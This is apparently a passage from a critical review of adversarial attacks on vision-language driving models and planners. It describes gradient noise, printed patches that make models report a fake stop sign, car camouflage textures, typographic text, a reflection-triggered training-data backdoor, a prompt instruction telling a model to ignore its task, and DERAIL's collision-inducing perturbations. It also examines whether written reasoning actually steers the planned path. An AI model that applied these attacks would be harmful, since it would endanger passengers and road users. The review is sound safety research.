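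ADvLM selects frames by comparing their attention maps, which show the parts of an image the model relies on most. It starts with the first frame, then repeatedly adds the frame whose map differs most from the average map of the frames already chosen. This avoids near-duplicates, which would add little, and covers more of the drive with fewer frames. ADvLM also warps frames to imitate a changing viewpoint.

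Zhang and colleagues tested DriveLM, which answers from single images, and Dolphins, which takes video. DriveLM's overall score, which combines accuracy, a grade from ChatGPT and text-matching measures, fell from 56.55 to 39.58 under the white-box attack and to 42.49 under ordinary PGD. Dolphins' score fell from 42.63 to 32.99 under the white-box attack and to 33.60 under PGD. The choice of frames matters only for Dolphins, since DriveLM used a single frame, and on Dolphins the full method lowered the score by 0.61 points more than PGD did.

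ADvLM's advantage is clearer when the test includes several wordings of each prompt:

| Wordings per DriveLM test case | Clean score | Under PGD | Under ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
| 3 | 56.79 | 49.14 | 44.78 |
| 5 | 57.16 | 55.49 | 50.54 |

With five wordings, PGD has almost no effect left, so the argument about prompts is well supported. But the drop ADvLM causes also shrinks by more than half, from 17 points to 6.6.

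The noise transferred less well between driving models. Noise computed on Dolphins lowered DriveLM's score by 7.49 points, and noise computed on DriveLM lowered Dolphins's by 3.09. The second result seems to depend heavily on the number of frames. Dolphins scored 39.54 with six frames but 42.31 with four, only slightly below its clean score. Noise from DriveLM affected the general-purpose GPT-4V more, lowering its score from 49.89 to 35.13, although AnyAttack, a general attack method, lowered it slightly further. Some of the same researchers later designed CAD for black-box attackers.

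Zhang and colleagues also tested ADvLM beyond recorded images. In the CARLA simulator, the attack lowered the infraction penalty factor of LMDrive, a language-based driving model, from 0.787 to 0.599, where 1 means no infractions. A small vehicle running Dolphins left its route in 7 of 10 attacked runs and in none of 10 clean ones. The researchers inserted the noise directly into the vehicle's camera data, so this test doesn't show that someone at the roadside could do the same.

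ADvLM looks for one pattern that works on many frames. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, instead attacked the continuity between frames. A video model can tell that a car is slowing only by comparing one frame with the next. Their attack first perturbs the areas around detected objects so that each selected frame matches its description less well. It then perturbs the areas where objects have moved, to reduce

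$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t=1}^{K-1} m_t\,\cos\big(E(f'_t),\,E(f_{t+1})\big)$$

where *E* turns a frame into features, $f'_t$ is the altered frame, $f_{t+1}$ the next one and $m_t$ a weight for motion. The cosine is near 1 when the features point the same way, so lowering it makes neighbouring frames look unrelated to the model. The coherence in the attack's name is therefore what it tries to destroy.

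Bin Jahlan and colleagues computed their attack entirely on surrogate models, then tested it on three other models using 800 videos from BDD100K and 85 scenes from nuScenes, two collections of recorded drives. They counted an attack as successful when the word overlap between a model's answers before and after it was less than half.

| Model | BDD100K, objects only | BDD100K, objects and motion | nuScenes, objects only | nuScenes, objects and motion |
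|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

The motion stage roughly doubles the attack's success rate against the two general-purpose models on BDD100K. Part of that increase may come from the extra noise alone. On the same videos, the similarity between altered and original frames fell from 0.93 to 0.82, and the paper reports no run with random noise of equal strength.

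For Dolphins, the only driving model of the three, the motion stage added nothing on BDD100K and about ten points on nuScenes. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving makes a model more robust. They may be right, but a model trained on a narrow subject also reuses vocabulary across answers, so its answers would overlap more even if the attack misled it just as often.

### Patches and painted cars

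Noise over a whole image is of little use to someone at the roadside, who needs an object. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, write a patch attack as

$$I_{\mathrm{adv}}=I\odot(1-M)+\delta\odot M$$

where the mask *M* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The scene *I* stays as it was outside the mask, and the pattern *δ* replaces it inside. The method searches for the pattern and the shape of the mask together.

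PhysPatch assumes an attacker with no access to the target model. It uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates and adjusts the patch until the features of the patched street scene resemble those of a picture containing a stop sign. It compares both a summary of the whole image and the strongest patterns among the local features. The search uses random crops that all include the patch, because crops without it don't help improve it. GPT-4o selects a plausible surface, such as the side of a parked vehicle, and PhysPatch shrinks the mask to about 1% of the image.

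Guo and colleagues used 992 nuScenes images without a stop sign and asked each model which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision. Under the PhysPatch attack, GPT-4o described a nonexistent stop sign in 40.3% of images, LLaVA-v1.6 in 38.4%, GPT-4.1 in 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 14.5%. Two older patch methods, one of them built for object detectors, succeeded on GPT-4o in less than 2% of images, while FOA-Attack, a recent general attack that also matches features, succeeded in 34.3%. Feature matching therefore accounts for most of PhysPatch's success, and the method's own additions account for about six percentage points on GPT-4o.

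This is good evidence that a small patch can transfer to commercial models the attacker has never examined, but weaker evidence about cars, because all the models were general-purpose ones from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues left out the driving models Dolphins and DriveLM, which they consider too closely fitted to particular datasets.

They also printed patches for ten real scenes and photographed them. The count of successes fell for every model:

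| Model | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%, so the test shows little more than that printing doesn't always destroy the effect.

A flat patch disappears from view when the camera moves round to the other side of the object. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, therefore compute a texture for the entire surface of a car that the driving model sees. In simplified form, they choose the texture *T* to minimise

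$$\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\cos\big(f_l(x),\,f_l(x_T)\big)$$

where *x* is an image of the ordinary car, $x_T$ the same image with the texture, and $f_l$ the features at layer *l*, with weight $\alpha_l$. The layers belong to the image encoder and to the projector, which converts the encoder's output into tokens for the language model. The formula contains no prompt. If the image tokens are already wrong when they reach the language model, the attack should work whatever the question, and this is the sense in which its designers call it universal.

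Kong and colleagues tested it on Dolphins with images rendered in CARLA. The texture succeeded on 78% of planning questions, 56% of prediction questions and 28% of perception questions. A random texture succeeded on none, so the car's unusual appearance doesn't explain the result. The higher success rate on planning than on perception fits the earlier point that a model can describe a scene correctly and still choose a wrong manoeuvre.

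Whole-image noise did badly in the same tests, with 2% to 8%. Kong and colleagues say this is because most of the altered pixels lie in areas that receive little of the model's attention. But ADvLM used whole-image noise to cut the same model's score by almost ten points, so the noise limit or the scoring method may matter more than where the altered pixels lie.

The camera positions are a larger worry. The images show the car from 5 and 10 metres, at camera angles of 22.5, 45 and 67.5 degrees. These angles probably measure how far the camera points down, which would put a camera at 10 metres and 22.5 degrees nearly four metres above the car. A windscreen camera at that distance points down at the car by only about 5 degrees. The attack succeeded less often at smaller angles, and its success rate fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10. A car travelling at 15 m/s with the brakes assumed in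 the crossing example needs 19 metres to stop, so an attack on a planner's advice would have to work from more than 10 metres away. Kong and colleagues add that the texture works mainly in white-box settings.

### Printed text

An attacker can put readable words in an image without needing gradients or thousands of queries. Researchers first found these typographic attacks in CLIP, where a written label could override what the picture showed. The 2024 study by Chung and colleagues applied them to driving models. Image tokens and text tokens share one sequence, so words inside the image can match the question more closely than the scene does.

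Chung and colleagues give a language model a question and its correct answer and ask for a short wrong answer of the same form, such as a different number of pedestrians. They can add wording that presents the wrong answer as the right one, and join several wrong answers to attack several questions at once. Their software then places the text on a background surface, such as a building, or on a moving object, such as a vehicle. The target models include LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp. The same text can work on many models because it exploits an ability they share. CHAI, a later printed-text attack, was tried on small vehicles.

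In one comparison, 7% of answers exactly matched the correct one with printed text, and 35% to 37% did with gradient noise computed on surrogate models. The images with text were also more similar to the originals, scoring 0.95 against 0.64 to 0.69. The similarity is high because the text covers a small area, but a passer-by could still notice it.

### A trigger planted during training

The attacks so far leave the model alone and alter what it sees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, alter the training data instead. They blend a faint reflection into a training image *x*:

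$$x'=x+\alpha\,(r * k)$$

Here *r* is a picture of something like a bicycle or a person, *k* is a filter that makes it look like a reflection, and *α* is a strength between 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers added these reflections to the front-camera view in 10% of the DriveLM training images and put a long irrelevant passage before the correct answer for each. A model fine-tuned on this data learns to associate the reflection with the passage. It learns the rest of the task from the other 90%, so ordinary tests may not expose the attack. Another group has used ordinary physical objects as triggers.

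The attack's success rate varied widely. With Qwen2-VL, a car's reflection set off one long passage in 45.8% of the images containing the reflection and another in 4.5%. A person's reflection never set off the second passage. LLaMA-Adapter, a larger model, responded in 13% to 43% of cases, and its overall score stayed near 57 throughout. The reflections were digital overlays, whereas a real windscreen reflection would shift and fade as the vehicle moved.

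The attack is meant to delay the model's useful answer. With one trigger, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 176.7 to 228.8 words. The extra 52 words are perhaps 70 tokens, which would take almost five seconds at the speed in Han and colleagues' example, though Liu and colleagues measured words, not time. The irrelevant passage comes first, so a token limit could cut off the useful advice entirely.

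### What counts as a changed answer

Every success rate above depends on a program or a model that compares texts. Take three invented answers:

- "The car should stop because the light is red."
- "The car should go because the light is green."
- "Stop at the red signal ahead."

The first two share 6 of their 10 distinct words, an overlap of 0.6. Under Bin Jahlan and colleagues' rule, a change from the first to the second counts as a failed attack, even though the decision has reversed. The first and third share 3 of 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.27, so a change from the first to the third counts as a success, even though the car stops in both cases.

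This problem also appears in real results. In the camouflage study, painting the car with a random texture reduced the average text similarity from 1.0 to 0.60, and the computed texture reduced it to 0.41. The random texture's drop was about two thirds as large as the computed texture's, yet it caused no successful attack on planning, prediction or perception.

Chung and colleagues found that even the ranking of the attacks depends on the measure. Printed text is far more harmful by exact matches, but the gradient attacks are more harmful by BLEURT and BERTScore, two learned measures of similarity. The design of the false answers probably explains this. "There are seven pedestrians" is wrong if there are five, but it reads almost like the correct answer.

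Using a language model as the judge can avoid some of these errors but introduces others. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They also attacked GPT-4o, got the target picture from it and used it to choose where to put the patch. This overlap doesn't show that the grades were biased, but having people grade a sample would have been a useful check.

### How good the answers were before the attack

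DriveLM answered 71.43% of the accuracy questions correctly on clean images and 52.38% under the ADvLM attack. The drop may be real, but the test may have been small. The clean, FGSM, PGD and ADvLM accuracies all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 42, but other rows don't, so 42 is only a guess at the number of questions. If it is right, ADvLM reduced the number of correct answers by eight, from 30 to 22. FGSM, another attack, raised accuracy to 73.81%, which would be one more correct answer than on clean images.

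Dolphins started with a lower overall score, 42.63, and FGSM also raised it, to 43.61. Since a deliberate attack can raise the score by about a point, a three-point drop from a transferred attack isn't very convincing, but the white-box drop of almost ten points is.

Two of the studies use the model's answers before the attack as the reference, rather than correct answers. In the camouflage study, the clean model has a text similarity of 1.0, which means that the reference is its own clean answer. Bin Jahlan and colleagues also compare each answer with the one before the attack, so a change from a wrong answer to a right one could count as a success. PhysPatch has a better baseline for its purpose, because the researchers removed images that contained a stop sign and the clean models reported no stop signs.

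### Whether the advice became dangerous

A benchmark score can fall without any change in how the model would drive. On Dolphins, ADvLM lowered the score by 17.7 points on weather questions and 11.8 on traffic questions, and changed it by 0.4 on time-of-day questions. A wrong answer about rain might make a car follow too closely, but it is much less urgent than a missed red light, and the overall score doesn't separate the two.

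Guo and colleagues came closer to testing a driving decision by asking the models to choose between braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight. They report that the attack succeeded in 37.4% of cases for GPT-4o and 17.5% for OpenAI's o3. They say they count only actions that the model takes because of the false stop sign. But under their grading instructions, an answer can pass if it mentions a stop sign in a traffic context, even if it doesn't mention the vehicle stopping. The attack could therefore count as a success even if the model chose "go straight" and mentioned a stop sign on a side road.

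The planning results also don't include how often each model chose to brake on the clean images. Some of those street scenes must contain a queue, a red light or a pedestrian. If a model was already going to brake there, the patch may have changed only its stated reason for braking.

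## Tests on recorded drives: attacks that change the planned path

A planned path shows whether the car would stop before a crossing, which a text answer can leave unclear, whatever its stated reason for braking. Researchers can measure the path in metres and compare it with the recorded positions of other road users, without needing a second model to judge the wording of an answer.

The car still never moves in these tests, though. A real car replaces its plan many times a second, so it follows only the start of each one. If a corrupted path drifts two metres sideways over four seconds, at a steady sideways acceleration, the car would move only about a millimetre sideways in the first tenth of a second. The error becomes dangerous only if the next plans contain it too, and an open-loop test can't show whether they would.

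### Noise, fog and lighting on Alpamayo R1

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, an open-weight model with 10 billion parameters, on 1,996 recorded clips. They ran each clip once with clean images and once under each of eight perturbations, which gives 15,968 pairs of clip and perturbation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, then analysed the same pairs by type of scene. Both researchers work at NVIDIA. (ReasonBreak, a separate study, tests later Alpamayo versions.)

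Four of the perturbations are random noise, with a standard deviation σ of 10, 30, 50 or 70. The others darken the images to 40% of their brightness, brighten them to 160%, or add light or dense fog. The researchers call all eight "attacks", but they didn't compute any of them against the model, so none is adversarial. The results therefore measure how far the path moves under image changes that don't target the model. The researchers left gradient attacks for later work.

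By the usual measure it hardly moves. The average displacement error from the human driver's path was 2.00 metres on clean images, 2.09 in dense fog and 2.30 under the heaviest noise. The researchers also compared each perturbed path with the model's own clean path, and those differences look much larger:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t^{\,\mathrm{perturbed}}-p_t^{\,\mathrm{clean}}\rVert^2}$$

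Under the heaviest noise, *D* exceeded 5 metres in 70.6% of clips. *D* combines the differences at 64 points, so a *D* of 5 metres means a typical distance of about 0.6 metres at each point, though Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe it as enough to leave several lanes at motorway speed. Two paths that start at the same speed and differ by a steady 0.07 m/s² in acceleration would reach a *D* of 5 metres, yet end only 1.4 metres apart after 6.4 seconds. A sideways gap of that size could put a car in the next lane, but a gap along the direction of travel often makes no difference on an open road.

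A different path isn't necessarily worse. Under the lightest noise, *D* exceeded 5 metres in 18.8% of clips, while the average error against the human driver rose by one centimetre. Alpamayo R1 picks its words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed, but a tiny change in the image can still change an early word, and everything after it may differ. Comparing clean runs with different seeds would show how much of *D* comes from this randomness.

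### One noise limit for every scene

*When and How Severely* allows the average error to rise by at most 15%, and over all clips the model meets this requirement up to σ = 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that one overall limit hides differences between scenes. A traffic light is still easy to see in heavy noise, but a car edging round a parked vehicle needs to locate the lane boundary to within centimetres, so a limit based on the average would be too strict at the light and too loose beside the parked vehicle.

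| Scene | Clips | Clean error | 15% of clean error | Highest σ within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 |

The argument is sensible, but these limits are weak evidence for it. The tests stopped at σ = 70, so four of the scenes may tolerate a higher σ. On the clips with a scene label, the overall average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, five millimetres over the budget of 2.209, so the overall limit is 50 rather than 70. In another set of runs in *Lost in Fog*, the error at σ = 70 rose by 11%, from 2.01 to 2.23 metres, and would have passed.

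When the researchers randomly resampled the clips 10,000 times, the limit of 70 for stop signals stayed the same in only 56% of the samples, and the limit for intersections did so in 58%. The limit for right turns stayed the same in 97.5%, but it is based on 40 clips. The limit of 30 for parked vehicles is based on seven clips.

Because the budget is a percentage, it also allows larger increases in error in scenes where the model was already inaccurate. A perturbation increased error by up to 0.36 metres in stop-signal clips, slightly more than the 0.34 metres in vehicle-following clips. The stop-signal clips stay within budget because their error without the perturbation is higher.

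### Six bands of severity

Alpamayo R1's explanation changed by at least one word in 5,443 of the pairs (34%). The average *D* was 21.8 metres in those pairs and 4.1 metres in the rest. The researchers describe this link as a correlation, since the damaged image may have changed both the text and the path. Path changes were about the same size whether the explanation was completely rewritten or only partly edited.

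Priyadershi and Frtunikj then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the values of *D* from the 5,443 pairs. They chose six curves using a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves. In the table, the typical distance per point is *D* divided by 8, the square root of 64.

| Band | Average *D* | Typical distance per point | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% |
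| C1 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% |

The bands reveal differences between conditions with similar average *D*. Among pairs with a changed explanation, the average was 23.3 metres for the heaviest noise and 21.0 metres for the brightened images, but the top two bands held 7.5% of cases with the noise and 4.9% with the brightening. Scenes differ more, with 11.8% of stop-signal cases in the top two bands compared with 2.9% of lane-keeping cases. An error at a signal can turn "stop" into "go" and move the end of the path by tens of metres, while an error in lane keeping usually produces a small drift.

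The six curves may not represent six distinct kinds of failure. A single smooth distribution with a long tail also takes several bell curves to fit, and we would expect its bands to grow further apart and emptier too. The researchers themselves treat the six curves as a summary of this dataset.

*D* also has no direction, so a car that stops at a green light can get the same value as one that drives through a red light. The researchers had no collision data, and they say that their "high-severity" label for the top two bands is only a proxy for actual harm.

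### Damaged images and damaged instructions

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, tested text as well as images. They corrupted recorded nuScenes drives in eleven ways and scored 64,559 planned paths for each system. Six corruptions affect the sensors: darkness, brightness, snow, rain, fog and motion blur. The other five affect the text prompt:

- wrong characters, as from bit errors
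- missing words, as from lost data packets
- spoken commands from the driver, some of which would break traffic rules
- passengers' conversation
- a malicious instruction to ignore the task and reply with a meaningless word

Only the malicious instruction is an attack in the usual sense, though an attacker could also fake a driver's command. None of these inputs involves a computed perturbation. To use the malicious instruction, an attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a way to write into its prompt.

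A language model can also fail to produce a usable path at all. Ordinary averages leave those cases out, so Liao and colleagues add a penalty for them:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{\text{collision rate, corrupted}}{\text{collision rate, clean}}\times\left(1+\frac{\text{invalid outputs}}{\text{samples}}\right)$$

A second measure, MCL2, does the same for path error. In both, 100% means no change.

The researchers also built RoboDriveVLM, a model that receives lidar and radar data as pictures alongside the camera images. They adapt the model before testing to make it more robust. It plans from the cameras alone, from lidar alone and from all the sensors together, and is then trained towards the output to which it gave the highest probability. The adaptation uses 32 samples without their correct answers. The table gives results before and after adaptation.

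| Prompt | Path error | Collision rate | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.39 → 0.39 m | 0.14 → 0.14% | 0 before |
| Wrong characters | 0.42 → 0.40 m | 0.16 → 0.14% | 0 → 0 |
| Missing words | 1.35 → 0.67 m | 0.63 → 0.47% | 0 → 25 |
| Driver's commands | 0.43 → 0.43 m | 0.23 → 0.13% | 0 → 0 |
| Conversation | 0.44 → 0.42 m | 0.15 → 0.13% | 0 → 0 |
| Malicious instruction | 0.40 → 0.39 m | 0.10 → 0.12% | 2,916 → 32 |

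Missing words damaged the planned path the most, even though they involved no attacker. The malicious instruction left the model without a valid path in about half the frames, but it didn't steer the car anywhere. When there is no valid path, the car's behavior depends on its fallback. In a dual-system design, the planner could continue alone, much as it would if the language module responded too late.

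The new measure works badly in this case. The collision rate among valid outputs fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, so even with the penalty the MCC was 100.95%, which would indicate that almost nothing had changed.

The driver's commands come closer to an attack that steers the car. They raised the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.23%, but each test had fewer than 6,000 frames, so this is an increase from roughly 8 frames to 13. The rate is also an average over both harmless and dangerous commands.

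Adaptation clearly helps against the malicious instruction and missing words. But the 32 samples came from the test data, so the model had been exposed to each kind of corruption before the test began. An attack with new wording might produce a different result.

Liao and colleagues included UniAD, a planner without a language model, in their sensor tests. Motion blur raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18% and DriveVLM's from 0.29% to 0.38%. The DriveVLM they tested was their own rebuild, which used a different language model, was trained without DriveVLM's private data, and lacked the second planner that DriveVLM-Dual adds.

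### Changing the choice between candidate paths

UniAD's result came from ordinary blur. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) used a method called DERAIL to deliberately attack planners that have no language model.

The four targeted planners share one design. Each turns the camera images into a map of features seen from above, uses a part called the scoring head to score a set of candidate paths, and selects the path with the highest score. It does not then check the road geometry separately. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three planners, from the GTRS family, choose among 4,096 to 16,384 stored paths.

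A small change in scores can make a planner choose a completely different path. In an invented example, braking for a pedestrian scores 2.0 and driving on scores 1.8. If an attack lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11, the planner drives on instead of braking.

The attacker can't follow a gradient through this choice, because a slight change in the scores usually leaves the winner the same. DERAIL therefore computes its perturbation on a weighted average of all the candidates:

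$$\hat\tau=\sum_{v}\frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \ell_j}}\;\tau^{(v)}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score of candidate path $\tau^{(v)}$, and a larger $\beta$ gives the leading candidates more weight. The average changes smoothly with the scores, so DERAIL can follow its gradient towards paths that drift sideways, change speed abruptly or keep going forward without steering. It doesn't require the correct path. During testing, the planner still chooses a path in its normal way.

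Bouzidi and colleagues had full access to each planner's weights. They altered only the front camera image, by at most 8/255 per colour value, and computed a new perturbation for every frame. They scored the paths on NAVSIM, where a simulated controller follows each path.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | At-fault collisions | Leaves the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0 → 38.4% | 2.0 → 32.0% |
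| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3 → 50.7% | 3.5 → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5 → 45.0% | 0.4 → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9 → 25.8% | 1.0 → 10.5% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results that is the rate of leaving the drivable area.)

An attack's goal strongly affects whether it causes collisions. Another attack with the same noise limit tried to make the image features as different as possible from the clean ones. DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%, so general damage to the features was not enough to raise it. That attack still has a reported success rate of 44%, because any drop in a drive's score counts as a success. DERAIL's 100% success rate uses the same definition, so the collision rates are more informative.

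Bouzidi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let *m* be the gap between the safe and the unsafe score, and *L* the most that a score can change per unit of change in the features. Their derivation shows that a feature change smaller than *m*/(2*L*) can't switch the choice. They state that a larger change is sufficient to switch it, but this doesn't follow, because *L* is only an upper limit. The evidence that the gaps are small enough to exploit comes from the experiments.

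Patches worked less well. The researchers digitally pasted a pattern onto the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away, using one pattern for each recorded drive. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a random pattern. GTRS-DP's rose only from 9.3% to 10.7%. The researchers tested each pattern on the same scenes they had used to compute it, so the patches could be less effective on new scenes.

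### The planner as a safeguard

DERAIL shows that an attacker can target the planner without changing the language module's output. The absence of a language model therefore doesn't make a planner with its own cameras a dependable check.

None of the four planners was part of a dual-system design, so the effect of a correct message in this situation is unknown. The message "decelerate" might widen the gap between the safe and the unsafe path, making it harder to switch the planner from the first to the second. Or it might have little effect, as when Senna's planner braked too late despite the right advice.

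Attacking both halves at once may be difficult. Bouzidi and colleagues found that noise computed on one planner had almost no effect on planners from a different family, which they attribute mainly to different image encoders and resolutions. Some of the effect carried over within the GTRS family, whose members share an encoder. Noise computed on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.86 to 0.78.

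If language modules behave similarly, that is a reason to keep the encoders in the two halves of a dual-system design separate. An attacker with both sets of weights could still search directly for one pattern that misleads both.

Accepting only the more cautious advice would help less against DERAIL than in the crossing example. This is because many of the corrupted paths veer off the side of the road, and a message about speed doesn't correct the steering.

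### Attacker access and collisions

| Study | What an attacker would need | What it shows about collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo R1 | No attacker in the tests | Nothing directly |
| RoboDriveVLM | For the malicious instruction, a way to write into the prompt | How often planned paths hit recorded road users within three seconds |
| DERAIL | The planner's weights, plus control of the front camera image or a patch on a nearby vehicle | How often simulated driving along a planned path causes a collision |

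The attack that requires access to a planner's weights and camera feed produced paths that hit things. Writing into a prompt may be far easier, but it mostly stopped the model from planning. Of the three papers, only DERAIL provides strong evidence that a computed attack can turn a safe plan into a colliding one.

Even there, each collision comes from following a single plan to its end. Computing the noise took one to two seconds per frame, too slow for a moving car, so Bouzidi and colleagues also tried applying one precomputed pattern to every frame. On a smaller set of drives, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.7% with the fixed pattern, compared with 44.3% with new noise for each frame. The same pattern could therefore corrupt one plan after another, as it would have to do to move a real car off course. In these tests, though, every frame still showed the road from the human driver's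 position, while a car following the bad plans would soon see the road from a different position.

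## Experiments on whether the written reasoning steers the car

In the fog and noise tests, Alpamayo R1's path moved much further when its explanation changed, but those tests couldn't show whether the change in the text caused this. If the path follows the text, an attacker can steer the car by corrupting the text alone. Otherwise, a corrupted explanation is harmless by itself, but an attack could send the car the wrong way while the explanation still looks sensible.

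### What it would mean for the text to steer

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe a model that reasons before it acts with two probabilities:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

Here *o* is what the model observes (the images, the prompt and the car's past motion), *z* is the reasoning trace and *a* is the path. The model writes the trace from the observation, then produces the path from both, and it can rely on either. At one extreme, $\pi(a\mid z,o)=\pi(a\mid z)$, so the observation affects the path only through the trace. At the other, $\pi(a\mid z,o)=\pi(a\mid o)$, so the observation affects the trace and the path separately, and the trace has no effect on the path.

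Researchers can't tell from ordinary outputs whether the written reasoning steers the car. A model could write "yield" and brake at an occupied crossing, then write "proceed" and drive on at an empty one, whether its plan follows the reasoning or comes directly from the observation. To find out which, researchers have to replace the reasoning while keeping the observation the same. If they write "proceed" at the occupied crossing and the model still plans to brake, the braking came from the observation.

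The strictest standard that Foutter and colleagues define requires a model to turn right if its trace includes that instruction, whatever the cameras show. A safe car probably shouldn't meet that standard. A model that ignores a false "proceed" in its trace because it detects a pedestrian avoids a collision, even though its explanation is less faithful.

The design also affects how easily the written reasoning can influence the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoVLA writes its path as tokens that follow the reasoning in the same sequence. Alpamayo passes its language model's internal state to a separate path generator, and ORION passes a planning embedding rather than the words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs in which the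 text and the path come from the same visual features and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. Developers use these designs because waiting for a long explanation is too slow for driving.

### Models trained without reasoning or without images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Senna-2, trained versions of the same model with different information removed. Their training set, DriveMind, has about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives. Each sample contains camera images and a text description of the car's speed, past positions and route. The model learns to produce a reasoning trace and the human driver's path. GPT-4.1 wrote the traces, given the correct scene data and the path the driver took next.

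The models were tested on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types. The table gives results at three seconds for versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
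| No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No speed, past positions or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

A model that receives no images drives about as well as one with images and reasoning, probably because continuing the car's recent motion is often correct over three seconds. If the human driver had begun braking for a red light, the model can predict further braking from the falling speed, even though it has no information about the light.

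This result reflects the test as much as the models. Song, Huai and colleagues themselves blame the benchmark for rewarding shortcuts. A pedestrian who steps out after the recorded motion ends would be a much harder test for the model without images.

They also tried to repair the link between the reasoning and the path with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training favours the better ones. The full model's scores fell slightly, to 92.25 and 91.74. This was a fairly weak attempt, because the rewards covered position, speed and answer format, and none directly required the path to follow from the reasoning.

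### Replacing the reasoning in a trained model

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models shows whether learning to write reasoning improves planning, but not whether one model's path depends on the content of its reasoning. That is a fair criticism of the training comparison, but Song, Huai and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They replaced the driving decision in the full model's trace with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model continue to the path. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had a similarly small effect, with scores of 92.36 and 92.27.

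If the path had followed the replaced decisions, the scores should have dropped sharply. But the scores are averages, so the path could have changed in a few scenes without affecting them much.

Manalu and colleagues measure the movement of the path itself. They edit a model's trace, for example by negating the decision, and subtract the movement that a harmless rewording causes:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},a_{\text{original}})-D(a_{\text{reworded}},a_{\text{original}})$$

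where *D* is the distance between two paths. Suppose a negated decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a rewording with the same meaning moves it by 0.7. Only 0.2 metres then comes from the change in meaning. Without the subtraction, a model that reacts to any unfamiliar wording would look as if it understood its own reasoning.

The experiments covered AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking the cameras, so the finding extends to models that other teams had built for driving. These models clearly use their cameras, whereas the models trained on DriveMind could do without them.

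### When past motion contradicts the text

Song, Huai and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that a language model gives to earlier tokens as it writes. When the model with the extra reinforcement learning wrote its path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the text about motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They take this as support for their view that the model plans mostly from past motion. But 19% isn't negligible, and attention weights don't measure how much a token changes the output, so experiments that replace the reasoning are better evidence.

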